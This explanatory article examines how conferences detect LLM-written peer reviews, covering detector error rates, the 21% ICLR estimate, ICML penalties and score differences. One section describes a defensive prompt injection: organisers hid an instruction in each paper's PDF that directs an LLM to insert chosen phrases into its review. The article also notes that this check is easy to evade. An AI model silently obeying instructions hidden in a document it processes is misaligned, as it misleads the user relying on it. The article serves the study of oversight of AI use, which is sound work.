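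The two tests differed because Saha and colleagues also gave the LLM the paper and told it to elaborate, which made the reviews about four times as long as the notes. But Anchor may also be responding to whose ideas a review contains, because it compares the review with what an LLM would say about the paper. It should therefore be less likely to flag a review containing a person's ideas, even in an LLM's words. This would make it a better guide to whose judgment the review contains, though still not a reliable one. Classifiers that Saha and colleagues built based on similarity to AI reviews misclassified between 4% and 8% of polished reviews.

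### How many innocent reviewers a detector accuses

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a conference tests every review. ICML 2026 received about 53,000 reviews under its no-LLM policy. If people had written all of them without AI, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human reviews would have flagged about 265.

The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how common AI-written reviews are:

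*share of flags that are wrong = false flags ÷ (false flags + correct flags)*

With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of human reviews, Anchor caught 83.7% of GPT-4o's reviews. If the conference had another 535 reviews written by that model, about 1% of the total, Anchor would catch about 448 of them. Adding the 265 false flags would make 713 flags, 37% of them wrong. If the model had written 20% of all reviews, only about 2% of the flags would be wrong, but Anchor would still falsely flag the same 265 human reviews.

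Pangram's developers report an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on human text. At that rate, it would wrongly class about five of 53,000 human-written reviews as AI. The rate is higher for reviews that people wrote and then polished with an LLM. If reviewers had polished 10,000 of the 53,000 this way, Pangram would class about 310 of those as AI.

The mistakes may also repeatedly affect the same people. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that an average error rate does not protect someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's. Such a person could be accused at every conference. People also pick up new phrases from what they read, so old human reviews may not reflect how people write now.

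A longer text gives a detector more evidence. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram on the 969 papers submitted to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 273 of them, Pangram detected AI-generated text in every passage it examined. According to Saha and colleagues, NeurIPS also considered the authors' own statements about their AI use, and rejected 178 papers for substantial use. A 350-word review usually fits into one passage, while a paper has many. If a merely polished paper had ten passages, each with an independent 3% chance of misclassification, Pangram would wrongly flag more than half of the passages in only about one in seven million such papers. But the errors may not be independent, because the same author's style runs through the whole paper.

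### A hidden instruction in the paper

To watermark reviews, the organisers put an instruction in each paper's PDF that tells an LLM to include certain phrases in its review. Because they choose the phrases at random, a reviewer's writing style cannot make a match likely, so the organisers don't need to know how people write.

Rao and colleagues describe a simple version in which the instruction specifies the opening words of the review. Their list of options produces 1,200 possible openings, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". The chance that a human review begins with the one chosen for that paper is at most 1 in 1,200. At that rate, there would be up to 44 false matches among 53,000 reviews. A conference that wants to avoid even one false accusation needs a much lower chance of a false match.

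ICML made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two of them at random for each paper. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. To get a false match, a human reviewer would have to use both of the phrases drawn for that paper. Suppose every human review happened to contain seven phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both drawn phrases were among a given review's seven would be

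*(7 ÷ 170,000) × (6 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 1 in 700 million*

and the chance of even one false match in 53,000 reviews would be about 1 in 13,000. ICML's own calculation gave a similar figure, 1 in 10,000. Someone also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was simply mentioning it.

In experiments by Rao and colleagues, one kind of watermark, an invented citation, appeared in an average of 98.6% of LLM-generated reviews. ICML tested its own watermark on newer models shortly before the submission deadline, and it worked more than 80% of the time for most of them. But the method catches only careless use, and ICML acknowledges that it is not difficult to avoid.

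A match shows that an LLM processed the paper's file and that some of its output reached the review, but not how much of the review the LLM wrote or whether the reviewer also read the paper. ICML therefore said it was making no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### The 21% estimate at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, authors at ICLR 2026 began sharing examples of reviews that nobody seemed to have checked. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM could not read the figures. Another pasted in an LLM's output, including its opening remarks to the user.

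ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders could check them for AI-generated text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the Pangram detector had classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated, and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. As a check, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

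That check makes it unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were written entirely by people. But Saha and colleagues object that "fully AI-generated" probably includes reviews that people contributed to. Their results suggest that if every reviewer had written a review and had an LLM polish it carefully, Pangram would have classed only about 3% as AI. Careless polishing could explain the 21% only if practically every reviewer had done it. A more plausible explanation for part of the figure is that some reviewers had an LLM expand their notes, because Pangram nearly always classes the resulting reviews as AI. The estimate is therefore good evidence that LLMs wrote most of the words in about a fifth of the reviews, but weaker evidence that a fifth of the reviewers contributed no ideas.

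ICLR first announced that it would use detectors to decide which reviews needed attention, and would rely on area chairs and their supervisors to identify the poor ones. It asked authors to report confidentially any reviews they had received that contained false claims or invented references. ICLR did not punish reviewers just because a detector flagged their reviews, but those responsible for very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

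ICLR told area chairs which reviews both of its detectors had flagged, and asked them to treat this as one sign of a possibly poor review, much as they would treat extreme brevity. It said it did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgments were reasonable just because an LLM had helped with the writing. It planned to drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for low-quality work.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, but it is hard to say by how much. If each misclassifies 3% of polished reviews and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about roughly 1 polished review in 1,000. If the same features of the text mislead both, that could rise to as many as 3 in 100. Area chairs had to make the final judgment, which they could do well only if they knew enough about the paper to recognise a bad review.

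### Penalties at ICML 2026

ICML took a stricter approach to reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. It enforced this policy with a watermark rather than general AI-text detectors, and flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. All of them had either asked for the no-LLM policy or said they would accept either of ICML's two policies.

ICML deleted the flagged reviews. The watermark had flagged more than half of the reviews written by each of 51 reviewers, so ICML deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Some of those papers already had a full set of reviews.

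The very low risk of false matches made such a severe penalty easier to defend. The penalty itself probably caused most of the harm to innocent people, since a rejected paper's other authors may have followed every rule. Area chairs also had to find replacements for some of the deleted reviews. ICML hoped that strong action would discourage others but had no comparison group to show whether it did.

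### Three measures of broken rules

In their ICML study, Kim and colleagues also measured violations in other ways, and the results under the no-LLM policy are far apart.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Reviews containing both hidden phrases | About 1.5% of 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using an LLM | 22.5% (165 of 732) |
| Pangram | Reviews not classed as wholly human-written | About 48% of a weighted sample |

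The watermark gives the lowest figure because it flags a review only if the reviewer gives the paper's file to an LLM, the LLM follows the hidden instruction, and its phrases remain in the submitted text. Reviewers who only asked an LLM to explain a theorem, or to polish a draft without attaching the paper, would not trigger it.

A very low rate of watermark matches is compatible with widespread LLM use. Under the permissive policy, the watermark flagged only 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, although 91.5% of surveyed reviewers with that policy said they had used an LLM. If the watermark caught the same fraction of users under both policies, the 1.5% match rate under the ban would mean that nearly half of the reviewers subject to it had also used one. That assumption is doubtful, because people breaking a ban have more reason to be careful, and different policies led people to use LLMs for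 different tasks.

The survey should have produced the highest figure if everyone had answered honestly, since it covered any use of AI, including use that leaves no trace in the text. It probably missed many violations, because it left out everyone already caught through the watermark and some people may have been unwilling to admit breaking a rule. Award-winning reviewers made up a large share of the respondents, but this seems to matter little, since adjusting for it changed the figure only from 22.5% to 23.3%.

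Pangram's 48% comes from a sample and could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 54%. It also includes "mixed" reviews. The ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and if such a tool rewrites whole sentences, Pangram might class the result as mixed. Reviewers' own writing may also have become more like an LLM's since 2017.

But light polishing is unlikely to explain the whole figure. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram classed about 25% of carefully polished reviews as AI or mixed. If every reviewer under the ban had only polished their review in this way, the figure should have been about 25%, not 48%. For it to reach 48%, LLMs would have had to contribute more heavily to at least 30% of the reviews. This calculation assumes that Pangram's error rates were the same at ICML as in the tests, which nobody has checked.

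The true rate is therefore probably well above the watermark's 1.5% and likely above the 22.5% who admitted using an LLM. None of the three measures counts how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper for them. A reviewer who used an LLM to polish a thoughtful review could count as a violator in the survey and in Pangram's results, just like one who never opened the paper.

Of the surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported using an LLM in at least one way the policy explicitly prohibited. About 24% had used one to think of feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers blamed their workload and uncertainty about which uses were allowed.

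Area chairs used LLMs nearly as often as reviewers did. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one in that role, most often to polish their writing or to summarise the reviewers' views. ICML's published instructions forbade this, although Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. An area chair who relies on an LLM's summary may be even less likely to notice that an LLM wrote a review.

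### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

Detecting AI-assisted reviews matters more if they differ from other reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared the two in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They adapted the word-frequency method to single texts and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if its estimated AI share was above 15%. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a single review provides far fewer words for the estimate than a whole conference's reviews.

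At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores on average than other reviews did, by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale for papers that showed little sign of AI and by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. LLMs appeared to favour papers that other LLMs had helped to write.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, to compare scores for the same paper. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were now 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher for weak papers but almost the same for strong ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so much of the apparent favouritism towards AI writing was probably generosity towards weak work.

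The researchers also had GPT-4o review papers without any human involvement. It gave nearly every ICLR paper a score between 6 and 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated it. Its scores for human-written papers were 1.6 points above human reviewers' scores, compared with a difference of 0.24 points for AI-assisted reviews. Reviewers who used an LLM may have lowered its score, ignored it, or asked only for help with the writing. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be better at separating good papers from bad ones.

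The pattern was different for meta-reviews, which area chairs write. Among papers with the same average score and level of reviewer disagreement, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the meta-review was AI-assisted. But when GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews alone for a sample of papers, it recommended accepting only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%. Sharma and colleagues reasonably infer that area chairs were not simply adopting an LLM's recommendation.

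AI reviews also differ in content. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews of five papers and found that GPT-4o seldom referred to particular sections or results and never cited specific related work, while the human reviewers usually included such details. In the word-frequency study, reviews that cited other work had a lower estimated AI share. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores.

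Emi argues that if reviewers were using AI only to express their own opinions, their scores should match those of other reviewers, so the higher scores show that they were handing over their judgment. This does not follow, because reviewers chose whether to use AI, and lenient reviewers may have chosen it more often. Suppose half of all reviewers are lenient and give an average score of 5.5, and the other half are strict and average 4.5. If 40% of the lenient reviewers and 20% of the strict ones use AI, and it doesn't change their scores, AI-assisted reviews will average 5.17 and the others 4.93. This 0.24-point difference is as large as the one Sharma and colleagues found for human-written papers.

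Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may be less experienced, less confident or busier, and any of these could affect their scores. The detection method might also contribute to the difference in scores. "Commendable" is a word of praise, so a generous human review may be more likely to look AI-assisted. Random assignment avoids most of these problems. The ICML trial found almost no difference in average scores between its two policies, but it compared permission to use LLMs rather than actual use.

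### Who wrote the words and who judged the paper

An area chair needs to know whether someone competent has read the paper and thought about its claims. Detectors instead estimate whether AI wrote the review. The likely results for five kinds of reviewer show the difference. The percentages come from the tests by Saha and colleagues.

| Who judged the paper | Who wrote the review | Pangram's likely verdict |
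|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | The reviewer | Human |
| The reviewer | The reviewer, with polishing by an LLM | Usually human, but AI in about 3% of cases |
| The reviewer, in brief notes | An LLM | AI in about 93% of cases |
| An LLM | The reviewer, in their own words | Probably human |
| An LLM | An LLM | AI in about 97% of cases |

The cases in the third and fourth rows are the hardest to judge. An expert who spends three hours on a proof, writes down four serious objections and has an LLM turn them into paragraphs will probably appear to have done no work, while a reviewer who asks an LLM for the paper's weaknesses and retypes them will probably appear conscientious. The watermark would also miss this reviewer unless the hidden phrases survived the retyping.

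Even a perfect detector would therefore leave the area chair with most of the original problem. People can also write careless reviews without AI, as they did long before LLMs existed. The complaint about empty space in an ICLR paper was better evidence of neglect than a detector's score, because anyone who had looked at the paper would have seen the figures. But an area chair would also have had to open the paper to recognise the mistake.
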